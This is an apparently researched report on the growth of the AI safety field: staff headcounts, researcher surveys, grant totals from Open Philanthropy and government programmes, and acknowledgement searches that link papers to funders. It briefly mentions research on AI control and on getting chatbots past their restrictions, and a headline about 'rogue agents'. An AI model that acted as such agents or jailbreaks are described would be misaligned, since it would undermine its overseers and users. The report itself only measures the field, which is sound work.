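The organisations McAleese named in 2022 hardly grew as a group, partly because three of them, including FHI, had ended their technical work by 2025. About two fifths of the people counted in 2025 worked at organisations that did not exist in 2022. Field-building grants are meant to produce new organisations, but governments and investors also create them. The largest newcomer is Britain's AI Security Institute, with 50 technical FTEs. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has 29.

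The "older organisations" row is harder to interpret because some of its 140 FTEs were probably among the 80 "others" in 2022, and some are people McAleese had missed. The 2025 list also has no row for independent researchers. These differences in coverage could account for the whole gap of 120 FTEs between his forecast and the 2025 count, which makes the comparison a weaker test of the forecast.

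The nearly sixfold rise in non-technical staff is much less reliable. Organisations on both lists slightly more than doubled, from 76 to 166 FTEs. About 120 more FTEs were at organisations that already existed in 2022 but were not on that year's list, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which both study AI's effects on society much more broadly.

### Who is missing and who should not be there

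A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that McAleese had counted only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. Many academics work on safety, some of them full time, without using that label, and the list omitted several Chinese groups. It also gave the researcher's own centre 10 technical FTEs, when the right number was about 18. McAleese accepted the main point and agreed that his total would leave out somebody who divides their time between ordinary language-model research and new alignment methods.

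The 2025 list includes only fifteen university groups, with about 130 FTEs, for the whole world, which is a large gap for a study of academic growth. In a 2024 reply to *What happened to the "only 400 people work in AI safety/governance" number*, McAleese projected a total of about 580 people from his old growth rate, but thought the true number could be much higher because safety research in universities had probably grown faster than the new organisations.

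Other errors make the total too high. The 2025 list includes 25 non-technical FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which also works on ethics and the humanities. A researcher there guessed that perhaps a quarter of them were relevant to the risks McAleese had in mind. McAleese replied that he had estimated the relevant fraction at each organisation and could lower the one for the centre. A commenter on the 2022 post had raised the same objection about several policy centres and suggested cutting that year's non-technical total from 93 to about 55. McAleese made some of those cuts.

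The company figures are guesses. McAleese estimated that DeepMind had 30 safety researchers and Anthropic had 40. When asked why the figures were so low, he explained that he had based them on the companies' published research agendas and output, and had counted only teams that worked on safety full time. One reader thought DeepMind's team had more than 40 people. McAleese conceded that his figures could be too low, since both companies had grown quickly. Companies don't publish everything, so their output is weak evidence of how many people they employ.

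Together, the objections suggest that the technical total is too low and the non-technical total is too high. A writer who needs one figure can say that roughly 600 people did technical work at known AI safety organisations in 2025, but this is not the number of AI safety researchers.

### Why papers outran the headcount

While the number of listed technical staff doubled, safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences rose from 48 in 2022 to 744 in 2025. That is about 0.2 papers per listed FTE in 2022 and 1.2 in 2025, a sevenfold increase. Either the listed researchers each published far more papers at these conferences, or people not on the list wrote most of the additional papers.

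A study of computer science as a whole makes the second explanation more likely. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, divided each paper equally among its authors, so that each of four authors gets a quarter of a paper. Under that rule

papers = number of authors × average output per author,

and any growth in papers splits exactly between the two factors. (They measure the growth in logarithms, so that the two parts add up.) Growth in the number of authors accounted for nearly all the growth in computer science papers between 2010 and 2025. In AI, its share was 102.7%, which means that average output per author fell slightly. Li and colleagues did not look at safety separately, but a sevenfold jump in productivity there would be a remarkable exception. A smaller rise is plausible if some researchers moved from blog posts to papers.

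Counts of authors also suggest that many people have worked on safety outside the listed organisations. Roytburg and Miller collected papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 9,634 people whose papers in the collection were all purely about safety. That is sixteen times McAleese's technical total, but their count is cumulative over six years, uses a looser definition of safety, and includes anyone who helped with even one paper.

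Only 1,233 of the 9,634 people in the safety-only group had written two or more of the papers. This undercounts regular safety authors, because a person with several papers is more likely to have one that also matches an ethics keyword, and Roytburg and Miller put such people in a mixed group. The mixed group has 2,328 authors with at least two papers.

As the number of authors per paper rises, the gap between the number of authors and the number of staff widens. According to *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026), the average AI preprint had about 4.4 authors in 2021 and 5.5 in 2025. If safety papers have as many authors as the average AI preprint, the 744 from 2025 had about 4,100 authors in total, nearly seven for every technical FTE on McAleese's list. That total counts some people more than once, but it covers only three conferences.

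A university group of six might write five papers on other subjects and one on getting chatbots to ignore their restrictions. That would add one paper and perhaps six authors to the safety literature without changing the headcount. A few hundred such groups could account for most of the growth at the conferences without anyone founding an organisation or taking a job in AI safety. This fits the finding that only about a quarter of the safety papers there have a traceable link to a safety organisation or funder.

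Headcounts cannot show whether these outsiders would have written their papers anyway. Some may have followed work that funders paid for, which would be spillover, and others may have come because language models were the most interesting thing to study. Li and colleagues found that most people posting their first computer science paper on arXiv had already published elsewhere. If newcomers to safety are similar, many of them were working researchers who took up another topic and did not need a fellowship to learn how to do research.

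### What AI researchers in general think of safety research

The field's growth depended on outsiders being willing to take up the subject, and surveys offer some evidence of when they became willing. AI Impacts has repeatedly asked researchers who publish at leading AI conferences how much society should prioritise AI safety research, relative to how much it does now. It describes this as research aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) brings together results from three rounds. A separate team ran a similar survey in 2019.

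| Survey | Respondents | Want safety prioritised more |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 167 | 49% |
| Zhang and colleagues, September–October 2019 | 524 | 68% |
| AI Impacts, June–August 2022 | 263 | 68% |
| AI Impacts, October 2023 | 1,329 | 70% |

The shift came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Support rose by 19 percentage points between 2016 and the summer of 2022, about four times the standard error of the difference. It then rose by two points, well within sampling error, over a year in which AI was constantly in the news.

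The 2019 result would place the change even earlier, but it is not strictly comparable. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, described AI safety more broadly, as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy" and better at doing what their operators intend, and they warn that the new definition may explain some of the increase. In their sample, 15% were "very familiar" with AI safety, which the survey defined as having worked on the topic. That is roughly 80 people, many of whom must have had the broad sense in mind, since the main conferences accepted only nine papers on safety in the narrow sense that year. An Open Philanthropy grant partly funded the survey, and only 17% of the researchers contacted completed any of it.

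Respondents could give any of these answers without committing to do anything. In 2023, Grace and colleagues also asked about the worry that an advanced AI system will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Fifty-four percent of respondents called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, but respondents generally did not think it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. The median probability that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, stayed at 5% in all three rounds.

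The wording also hides some changes, because people compare the priority they want with the priority they think safety already has. A steady 70% could mean that they wanted more in 2023 than in 2022. The respondents were not a fixed panel either, so support could have risen because the many newcomers publishing in AI held different views, even if nobody changed their mind.

By mid-2022 about two thirds of the surveyed researchers wanted safety to have more priority, but the large increase in papers came only in 2024. Early field-building, *Superintelligence* and the progress of deep learning may each have helped to create this support, since they came before or during the years when opinion shifted. But support alone did not produce many papers, so the later increase must have had a cause that arrived or grew stronger after 2022, such as capable language models, more money or both.

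## Grant records: who paid, how much and for what

More money is one possible cause of the jump in papers after 2022, and grant records show roughly when the money became available. Open Philanthropy publishes many of its grants with the recipient, date and amount, and the smaller funds publish lists or yearly totals. Governments mostly announce budgets, and AI companies rarely disclose what their safety teams cost. Philanthropy is therefore much better documented than other sources, though published totals for the same funder and year can differ sixfold.

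### Open Philanthropy's yearly totals

Open Philanthropy's recorded giving for technical AI safety rose from $1.2 million in 2015 to $6.6 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017. It peaked at $81.7 million in 2021 and had fallen to about $46 million by 2023.

A few large grants account for much of this movement, because the totals count each multi-year grant in full in the year it was awarded. In 2016 the University of California, Berkeley, received $5.6 million to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The grant was for five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, but it makes up 85% of the 2016 total.

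The 2017 total includes $30 million for OpenAI, then a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) describes a grant of $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, which gave Karnofsky a seat on the board, rather than from the money. Most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing AI in general, so the $30 million can't be treated as spending on safety research. Without the grant, the 2017 total is $13.2 million.

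*Open Philanthropy's AI grants* analyses 107 grants made from 2015 to 2021 across the funder's whole AI programme. Annual funding rose by about $9 million a year on average, but the correlation between year and funding was only 0.65, and seven years are too few to rule out chance. The size of individual grants showed no trend.

The yearly totals also seem to mix technical research with policy. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese, who made the headcounts, estimates that Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023. A finer breakdown gives $24.6 million for technical safety and $18.4 million for governance, which together make up nearly all of that total. If earlier totals also include policy grants, the 2021 peak overstates spending on technical research.

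For 2024, at least four figures are in circulation.

| Open Philanthropy in 2024 | What the figure covers |
|---|---|
| $28 million | Technical safety grants on its website with two months of the year left |
| About $50 million | Technical safety research, full year |
| $63.6 million | McAleese's count of AI safety grants |
| $168 million | Technical safety, security and field-building |

Somebody arrived at the $28 million figure by classifying the grants in the public database, mostly from their names. A member of Open Philanthropy's staff replied that the year wasn't over and that some approved grants were not yet on the website. The figure of about $50 million is from *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* by the funder's chief executive, Berger (2025). He also warned that the database was becoming a less accurate guide to the organisation's work because it generally leaves out money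 from donors other than Good Ventures. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who provide most of Open Philanthropy's funds.

Technical grants roughly doubled, from $24.6 million in 2023 to about $50 million in 2024. This comparison is imperfect because the two figures come from different methods, but it is much fairer than comparing $46 million for 2023 with $28 million for 2024, which would suggest a fall of about two fifths. The $46 million includes policy grants, and the $28 million is incomplete.

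The incomplete count also suggested that technical funding, excluding tests and benchmarks of AI systems, had fallen by about 80% since 2022, to about $9 million in 2024. Berger puts spending on benchmarks at roughly $25 million, which would leave about $25 million for other technical work. If the 2022 figure was right, funding for that other work fell by a little under half.

That is still a substantial fall during a period when safety papers were multiplying. A shortage of money was not the only limit on the field. Berger wrote in 2025 that Open Philanthropy had expanded its technical funding too slowly, partly because it struggled to hire senior staff and had been disappointed by earlier grants. Favaloro, who makes its technical safety grants, also blamed a shortage of grantmakers. He added that when the team looked for opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent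 projects ready to fund.

### The smaller philanthropic funds

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $5.5 million across all its causes in 2020, $19.4 million in 2021, $18.1 million in 2022, $42.3 million in 2023, $24.0 million in 2024 and $34.9 million in 2025. For 2024, McAleese used a lower total of $19.9 million and classed $13.2 million of it, about two thirds, as AI safety.

The Long-Term Future Fund is much smaller, giving about $4.3 million to AI safety in 2023 and $4 million in 2024, by McAleese's estimates. Its median safety grant was $25,000, compared with $100,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $257,000 at Open Philanthropy. A grant that size can pay for one person to study or do independent research for a few months, so the fund may have helped more newcomers than one would expect from its budget.

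The FTX Future Fund started in February 2022 and had given AI safety projects about $20 million by June. This was more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to all its causes that year. McAleese estimates that the total through August was about $32 million. FTX went bankrupt in November, and many recipients of later grants had to return the money. A list of announced grants therefore overstates what grantees could spend.

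### What reached universities

No funder publishes a running total of its AI safety grants to universities. Open Philanthropy's grant pages do give a minimum for one funder.

| Recipient | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| CHAI, Berkeley | 2016 and 2021, five years each | $17.5 million |
| PhD students | Fellowship classes of 2019 to 2022 | $7.5 million |
| Jacob Steinhardt's group, Berkeley | Computing, three years | $2.6 million |
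| FHI, Oxford | 2017 | $2.0 million |
| Percy Liang's research, Stanford | 2021, three years | $1.5 million |
| CHAI, through a nonprofit | Researchers and interns | $1.2 million |

These grants add up to about $32 million, roughly a tenth of the $304.5 million in Open Philanthropy's annual totals from 2015 to 2024. The true share is higher, because the table leaves out an earlier grant to Liang, the first fellowship class and university benchmark projects. Open Philanthropy also gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to found the research centre CSET in 2019. Including that grant would bring the sum to about $87 million, but CSET mainly does policy research, so it should have little effect on the number of technical papers.

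Open Philanthropy wanted some of these grants to build a field as well as pay for research. It supported CHAI partly because it thought an academic centre would help establish AI safety as a subject and make it easier for researchers to enter. According to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*, it hoped the Stanford grant would "help to build a pipeline for younger researchers" as well as speed up technical work.

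Searching the database for universities would miss some of this money. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists the fellowship as the recipient, although it was meant to support doctoral students. Some support for CHAI went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that helps university groups. Open Philanthropy gave the nonprofit $705,000 for work with CHAI, partly to employ machine-learning researchers, and *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships* records another $500,000. Entries can also change years later. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* lists $11,955,246 for the renewal of CHAI's grant, but notes that the amount was updated in April 2024.

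Nonprofits and companies received larger sums. OpenAI received $30 million, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, received about $25 million from 2021 to 2023. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records $5.2 million for the center, a nonprofit that combines research with field-building. After a first grant of $500,000, MIRI received $3.75 million over three years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*.

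In early 2025 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical safety research, with at least $40 million available, nearly as much as it had committed to technical research in all of 2024. This was potentially a large new source of funding for academics, but Berger did not say how much would go to universities.

### Government money from 2023

Open Philanthropy also helped fund the first large American government programme on AI safety. In February 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the basic research at American universities, announced $20 million over two years in its *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). NSF planned about nine awards a year of up to $1.5 million each. Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million to pass on to researchers through the programme.

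Applicants had to define safety precisely for a particular system and show how they would test or prove it. The call covered methods for interpreting models' internal logic but excluded research on securing systems against adversaries. That exclusion ruled out much of the work on getting chatbots to ignore their restrictions, which became a large part of the narrow safety literature.

In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, all led by universities. Only two, at Harvard and UCLA, were clearly about generative AI. Most of the others dealt with robots, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. The grants increased academic funding for AI safety in the broad sense, but the narrow counts would probably exclude most of the resulting papers.

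The British government committed more. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. McAleese describes the taskforce's planned work as communication about AI risk, international coordination and regulation, so the £100 million was not a fund for academic research. The institute's Alignment Project is closer to an academic research fund. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the project's first 60 grants and a total fund of £27 million, including money from partners. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs high-risk research, has a separate £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. Canada has promised its safety institute C$50 million over five years, and Australia has promised A$29.9 million over four.

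### Adding the funders together

Government funding became important in 2023, but the records do not show it overtaking philanthropy. An itemised list of 79 grants and public programmes, converted to dollars, contains about $339 million from governments and $415 million from philanthropists. Governments are the largest source in the list from 2024 onwards, but the list is missing most of Open Philanthropy's recent grants. Its total for all funders from 2024 to mid-2026 is about $335 million, less than Open Philanthropy alone committed in 2025. Open Philanthropy's own totals for 2024 and 2025 add up to $519 million, more than all the listed government budgets together, some of which cover several years.

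The same list contains $176.8 million in individually entered grants from Open Philanthropy, while its annual totals add up to $304.5 million. Both figures cover the same funding, so adding them would count many grants twice.

Joint programmes cause double counting too. The NSF programme's $20 million already includes $5 million from Open Philanthropy, so counting that contribution separately gives $25 million. According to McAleese, about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022 came from Open Philanthropy, so adding both funders' grants overstates the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* commits $7.5 million to Britain's £27 million Alignment Project, roughly a fifth of the project's total. The list of 79 entries gives the British institute $159 million, which is the £100 million plus the project's full £27 million, converted at $1.25 to the pound. The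 list therefore counts company money as government spending.

A search limited to Open Philanthropy's AI programme would miss some of its grants for AI safety field-building, because they are filed under other categories. *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* lists two grants for the training programme MATS, together worth about $2.4 million, under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building".

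Estimates for the whole field differ even more. McAleese counted $111.2 million from all the main grantmakers in 2024, with 57% from Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists gave roughly $9 billion to $15 billion to climate work in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security, at least four times McAleese's total. The gap could be partly due to grants missing from public databases and to the broader scope of "safety and security".

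Neither total includes what AI companies spend on their own staff. McAleese estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and the smaller company Conjecture together spent $32 million a year on safety research, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He multiplied the size of each safety team by an average salary and doubled the result to cover other costs. The doubling is a rule of thumb based on two nonprofits, MIRI and Redwood, whose total expenses were 1.6 and 3.3 times their wages. McAleese thought the result was probably too low, since companies are likely to spend much more on computing. This guess also predates the companies' recent expansion, so it is not a reliable figure for 2026.

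### Money and papers by subfield

The list of 79 entries assigns only $1.04 million to interpretability. A narrow arXiv search finds 69 interpretability papers in 2021 and 657 in 2025. One way to measure the mismatch is

(papers in the subfield ÷ dollars for the subfield) ÷ (papers in all subfields ÷ dollars for all subfields),

which would be 1 if interpretability produced papers at the average rate per dollar. The result is about 37.

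If the $1.04 million had been the only funding, it would have had to pay for about 1,190 papers between 2021 and 2025 at under $900 each, which is not enough to support a doctoral student for a month. Most of the money must have come from other sources. Some probably came from general-support grants, which rarely appear under one subfield because the recipient chooses the research. The NSF programme and a $10 million grant round that OpenAI announced in December 2023 both covered interpretability. Anthropic and other companies pay their own interpretability researchers, and universities pay academics who may never have applied for a safety grant.

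The ratio is also very unstable because its denominator is so small. If a fifth of Redwood's $25 million had gone to interpretability, a share chosen only for illustration, the ratio would fall from 37 to about 6. Including the $50 million that Goodfire, an interpretability company, raised from investors would push the ratio below 1, and interpretability would appear to have too few papers for its money. Investors expect a return, so their money isn't equivalent to a grant, but it does pay researchers.

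The list assigns $96.7 million to evaluations, which are tests of what AI systems can do and how they behave, but more than two thirds of this consists of the full budgets of government bodies in Canada, Australia and the European Union. Only $1.5 million comes from Open Philanthropy, although Berger reported roughly $25 million for benchmarks in 2024 alone.

Some mismatches between grants and papers are too large for better records to remove. The list has no grants for training models on human feedback, although papers on it have multiplied since 2021. Companies wanted the method for their products, so it no longer needed philanthropic support. AI control has had generous funding through Redwood but accounts for very few papers at the main conferences. A funder can therefore greatly influence a subfield without adding much to the total number of papers, while most of the growth happens in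 subfields with other sources of money.

Recorded grants for governance rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, faster than the number of governance papers on the arXiv. The output of these grants is harder to judge because policy researchers often write reports for governments, which an arXiv search would miss, so a low number of papers per dollar is weak evidence that they produced little.

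### The increase in 2025 and 2026

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

The largest grant is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Redwood is to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to receive $68 million over three. These three grants total nearly $300 million, about as much as Open Philanthropy's annual totals for 2015 to 2024 combined. None of the three recipients is a university. Coefficient Giving has also approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute that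 will encourage leading mathematicians to work on safety.

The headline figures are commitments, and some may never be paid in full. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution also plans to pass some of the base on to other researchers, so that money could appear in the records twice. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Coefficient Giving was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026, half of it to global health charities that GiveWell recommends. That leaves about $1 billion for everything else, including biosecurity and animal welfare, yet the funder expects to commit more than that to AI safety alone that year. It may pay some of those commitments in later years, or its plans may have grown.

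Other donors are also expanding their giving. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that in 2026 the adviser Longview Philanthropy will direct $350 million to AI safety and the OpenAI Foundation will give $250 million, up from nothing in 2025. Both are rough projections. For instance, the *Bulletin* calculated the Longview figure by doubling six months of growth in a total on Longview's website.

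Much larger sums may follow if Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public. TNW reports that Berger expects wealth from AI to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That figure builds on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who put the charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion. Paying out 10% of that a year would give $37 billion. The projection covers all causes, and nobody knows what share would go to AI safety. The money also depends on the companies' valuations, so a fall in their share prices could cut the budgets of organisations that study their models.

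Coefficient Giving is spending more now partly to prepare for these donors. It argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. Some of the 2026 grants are therefore meant to increase how much money the field can use later. None of the 2026 grants can have caused the papers that conferences accepted by 2025.

### What recipients would have done without the money

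Grant records show how much funders spent, but the same amount can have a large effect on research or almost none. In 2017 Open Philanthropy noted that OpenAI had substantial income from other sources, which was less true of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grantees. OpenAI would probably have continued much of its research without the grant, whereas a small nonprofit might have closed or never opened without one. The 11 university teams that won the first NSF awards already had relevant expertise, and some might have found funding for similar work elsewhere.

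Growth in the field can also attract money. Berger said that technical safety research had become more fruitful, partly because language models had progressed rapidly, and that Open Philanthropy had expanded its grantmaking in response. Grants and papers can therefore increase together because language models made safety research more promising to both funders and researchers. Grant dates can rule out later money as a cause of earlier papers, but they cannot separate the effect of earlier money from the effect of language models.

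## Funders named in papers: acknowledgements and affiliations

Grant records do not show which papers the money helped produce, but many papers name their funders in the acknowledgements, and nearly all list their authors' employers. In 2026, the compilers of the three-conference count searched the safety papers in that count for these details.

### How the search works

The compilers listed safety organisations, training programmes and funders by hand, then used a program to search for each name in papers' acknowledgements and front matter, which gives the authors' affiliations. A match alone doesn't establish a tie, since a paper may name OpenAI only because it tests one of OpenAI's models. The compilers therefore used a language model to classify each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention. Only affiliations and acknowledgements count as ties.

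The language model then chose a lead organisation for each tied paper. A company qualifies only if its own authors led the work, so a single Google DeepMind co-author among university researchers isn't enough. The rule is looser for training programmes, so MATS can count as the lead even if only the acknowledgements mention it. The model also credited Mila, a large machine-learning institute in Montreal, with some papers that its members had only co-written or mentored.

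The ranking depends on which affiliations are counted. MATS leads 48 papers, Mila 46 and DeepMind 42. When every affiliation is counted, DeepMind has 107 papers (65 of which it did not lead), OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51.

### The share of growth with a tie

The compilers could retrieve the full text of about 2,300 safety papers, about 600 of which have a verified tie. Their totals for the first and last years also imply a figure for the years between.

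| Year | Papers with a tie | Safety papers searched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5 | 9 | 56% |
| 2020–2025 | about 445 | about 1,320 | about 34% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 150 | 954 | 16% |

The annual number of searched papers rose by 945 between 2019 and 2026, from 9 to 954. The number with a tie to anything on the list rose by 145, from 5 to 150. Tied papers therefore accounted for about 15% of the increase (145 ÷ 945).

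Nine papers are too few for a reliable starting share, but this hardly affects the 15%. The result would be 16% if none of the nine had a tie and 15% if all of them did. The choice of final year matters more, because 2026 has the lowest share in the table. The 15% covers only the growth in yearly output. Among all the papers since 2019, about 26% have a tie.

Some ties are missing from the data. The compilers could not retrieve 45 ICML papers from 2026 because their titles had changed. If all 45 had ties, the 15% figure would rise to 19%. The search also covers only each paper's first page and first block of acknowledgements, and the compilers estimate that it missed about 10% of affiliations. Correcting for those missed affiliations alone would raise the figure to about 17%.

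Funders' name changes can also cause errors. A list with only Open Philanthropy's old name would miss some papers from 2026. Authors also write the same funder's name in different ways. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), for example, credits "Open Philanthropy/Good Ventures" alongside Microsoft and the Sloan Foundation.

### How much of this is philanthropy

The 15% includes papers tied to AI companies as well as to philanthropists. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic have authors on between 107 and 232 of the about 600 tied papers (roughly 18% to 39%), depending on how much their papers overlap. The 15% also includes papers from Mila, which shouldn't be attributed to field-builders because most of Mila's researchers work on machine learning in general.

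A narrower measure is the number of papers that name a philanthropic funder in their acknowledgements. Open Philanthropy appears in 120, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. That makes at most 138 papers, or 6% of those searched, because some may name more than one funder. Adding the 48 papers led by MATS, which Open Philanthropy helps to fund, raises the maximum to 186, or 8%.

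The two small numbers probably understate how much research those funders supported. Some of the people the Long-Term Future Fund supports write for forums rather than conferences, and much of the research from the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grant round would have appeared before 2019, when the count begins.

### How completely papers name their funders

Paul-Hus, Desrochers and Costas (2016), in *Characterization, description, and considerations for the use of funding acknowledgement data*, warn that authors may forget to acknowledge a funder or may thank one that did not support the work. But they also report that more than half of the publications the Austrian Science Fund had paid for were found only by searching acknowledgements.

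The best way to test how often papers report their funding is to check papers already known to have been funded. *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements* (Grassano, Rotolo and colleagues, 2016) collected three studies that did this. Funding was reported in 73% of papers from a European biotechnology programme, 75% of those funded by Australia's medical research council and 53% of those from Dutch climate programmes. If safety researchers leave out Open Philanthropy equally often, it supported between 160 and 227 of the searched papers (7% to 10%), rather than just the 120 that name it.

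Grassano and colleagues got a more reassuring result. They read 7,510 British cancer papers from 2011 and found that 52% named a funder. They then emailed authors from a sample of the remaining papers, and estimated that fewer than 3% of all the papers had outside funding but named no funder. That estimate rests on 77 replies, of which only about 13 revealed an outside funder. The survey also excluded papers that named at least one funder, so it would have missed those that named one but omitted another. The lower rates from the other three studies are therefore a better guide to how often authors omit a particular funder.

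AI papers may name their funders less completely than cancer papers do. *The Rise of AfricaNLP* (2025) covers 1,902 papers on language processing for African languages and identified supporting organisations in the acknowledgements of only 412. Many of the others had no acknowledgements section, or thanked only people such as reviewers and data annotators. Some of that research may have had no outside funding, so these figures don't show how often papers omit their funders.

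Acknowledgements also tend to focus on outside funders and neglect an institution's own resources, according to *Research Funding in the Middle East and North Africa* (2023). A researcher at a nonprofit that depends on Open Philanthropy grants may list the nonprofit as an affiliation and never mention Open Philanthropy. The search would record a tie to the nonprofit, if it is on the list, but would not add to Open Philanthropy's count of 120. A hand-made list can easily miss organisations, since one database of AI safety grants now contains more than 700 funders and 1,800 recipients.

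Automatic extraction also adds errors. Grassano and colleagues compared their hand-coded data with Web of Science, the commercial index, which had the wrong number of funders for 32% of papers, usually too many. In one case the authors reported no funding but declared possible conflicts of interest, and the index recorded every organisation in that declaration as a funder. The language model's check in the safety search is meant to catch mistakes like this.

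Even a correctly identified link between a paper and a funder may be weak. In *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024), one author thanks Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship, and the co-authors thank about a dozen other sources. A search that checks only whether a paper names Open Philanthropy would give this one as much weight as a paper Open Philanthropy had paid for entirely. Shared funding is common in other fields too, and the British cancer papers that named any funder listed 3.3 on average.

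### Papers without a tie are not unfunded

The 85% may include funded research, because the search covered only the names on its list. A study of AI conferences in general gives a better idea of who else funds AI research. Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, used acknowledgements to sort 49,811 papers from ten conferences by funder, mostly to measure the role of large technology companies. Between 2018 and 2022, companies funded 10% of the papers and public or nonprofit bodies funded 51%. The remaining 39% named no funder. Gnewuch and colleagues treat the funding figures as lower bounds, because authors sometimes forget to disclose support.

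If safety papers are similar, ordinary science funders paid for many of the ones with no tie to a safety funder. Researchers with a general machine learning grant could start working on safety without applying to a safety funder.

Open Philanthropy's 120 papers are about 5% of the safety papers. All companies together funded about twice that share of AI papers. Cancer Research UK appears in about 13% of all British cancer research papers, and in 24% of those that named a funder. By this measure, Open Philanthropy is a large funder of safety papers but does not dominate its field as Cancer Research UK does, even though Open Philanthropy has provided most of the philanthropic money for safety.

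### Why 15% is neither a floor nor a ceiling

A tie shows that an organisation had some part in a paper. It doesn't show that the paper would otherwise be missing, and the lack of a tie doesn't show that the paper owes the organisation nothing. The number of papers that the listed organisations caused in a given year is

(recorded ties + missed ties) × share that would not otherwise exist + spillover.

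The search tied 150 of the 954 papers from 2026, or 16%, to the listed organisations, but the share those organisations caused could be smaller or larger. Suppose the search missed no ties, half of the 150 papers would have appeared anyway, and funded work led to no other papers. The organisations would then have caused 75 papers, or 8% of the total. If instead all 150 depended on them, and so did a quarter of the other 804 because they built on earlier funded work, the organisations would have caused 351 papers, or 37%. Both sets of assumptions are invented, but both are consistent with the 150 ties.

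Funders may support work that would have happened anyway, even when they fund well-known safety researchers. When a reader of Riedel and Deibel's database suggested adding papers by Dan Hendrycks, who later co-founded the Center for AI Safety, one of the compilers called them "very borderline" and thought the work would probably have happened even if nobody were doing research out of concern about transformative AI. If that is right, a grant for such work would create a tie between funder and paper without adding much to the literature.

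### The seed argument

Defenders of early field-building can accept all these numbers and still credit it with most of the growth. They can argue that funded researchers turned vague worries into problems others could work on, and supplied the methods and first results. On this view, later researchers needed no safety grant because the hard part was done, and a falling share of papers tied to safety funders would be a sign of success.

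Training on human feedback is the best example of early safety work leading to a widely used method. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history built from a table of 323 dated events, traces the method from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016 to a 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, and then to the technique companies now use to train their chatbots.

It is less clear that philanthropists started this work. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) was written mainly by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. Open Philanthropy made its large grant to OpenAI in March 2017, only three months before the paper appeared, so the grant can't have had much to do with it. Companies also had a strong commercial reason to make chatbots follow instructions, and might have developed something similar a few years later.

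Interpretability also seems to have grown from early work at companies. The *Genealogy* dates the modern approach, which tries to work out a network's internal mechanisms, to the "Circuits" articles that Chris Olah and colleagues began publishing in 2020, when he was at OpenAI. Work at Anthropic followed in 2021. Grants specifically for interpretability were very small. A few influential papers may well have prompted hundreds of others, but most of the credit would go to the companies that employed their authors, unless one also credits donors with helping to start those companies.

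### How citations could test it

If later researchers built on funded work, they should cite it. A first test would take the safety papers without a tie, collect their references and see how often they cite tied papers. Gnewuch and colleagues have a measure that would suit this, which they call the citation preference ratio. Applied to safety papers, it would be

citations to tied papers ÷ (citations to all safety papers × tied share of all safety papers).

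A result above 1 would mean that authors cite tied work more than its share of the literature would predict.

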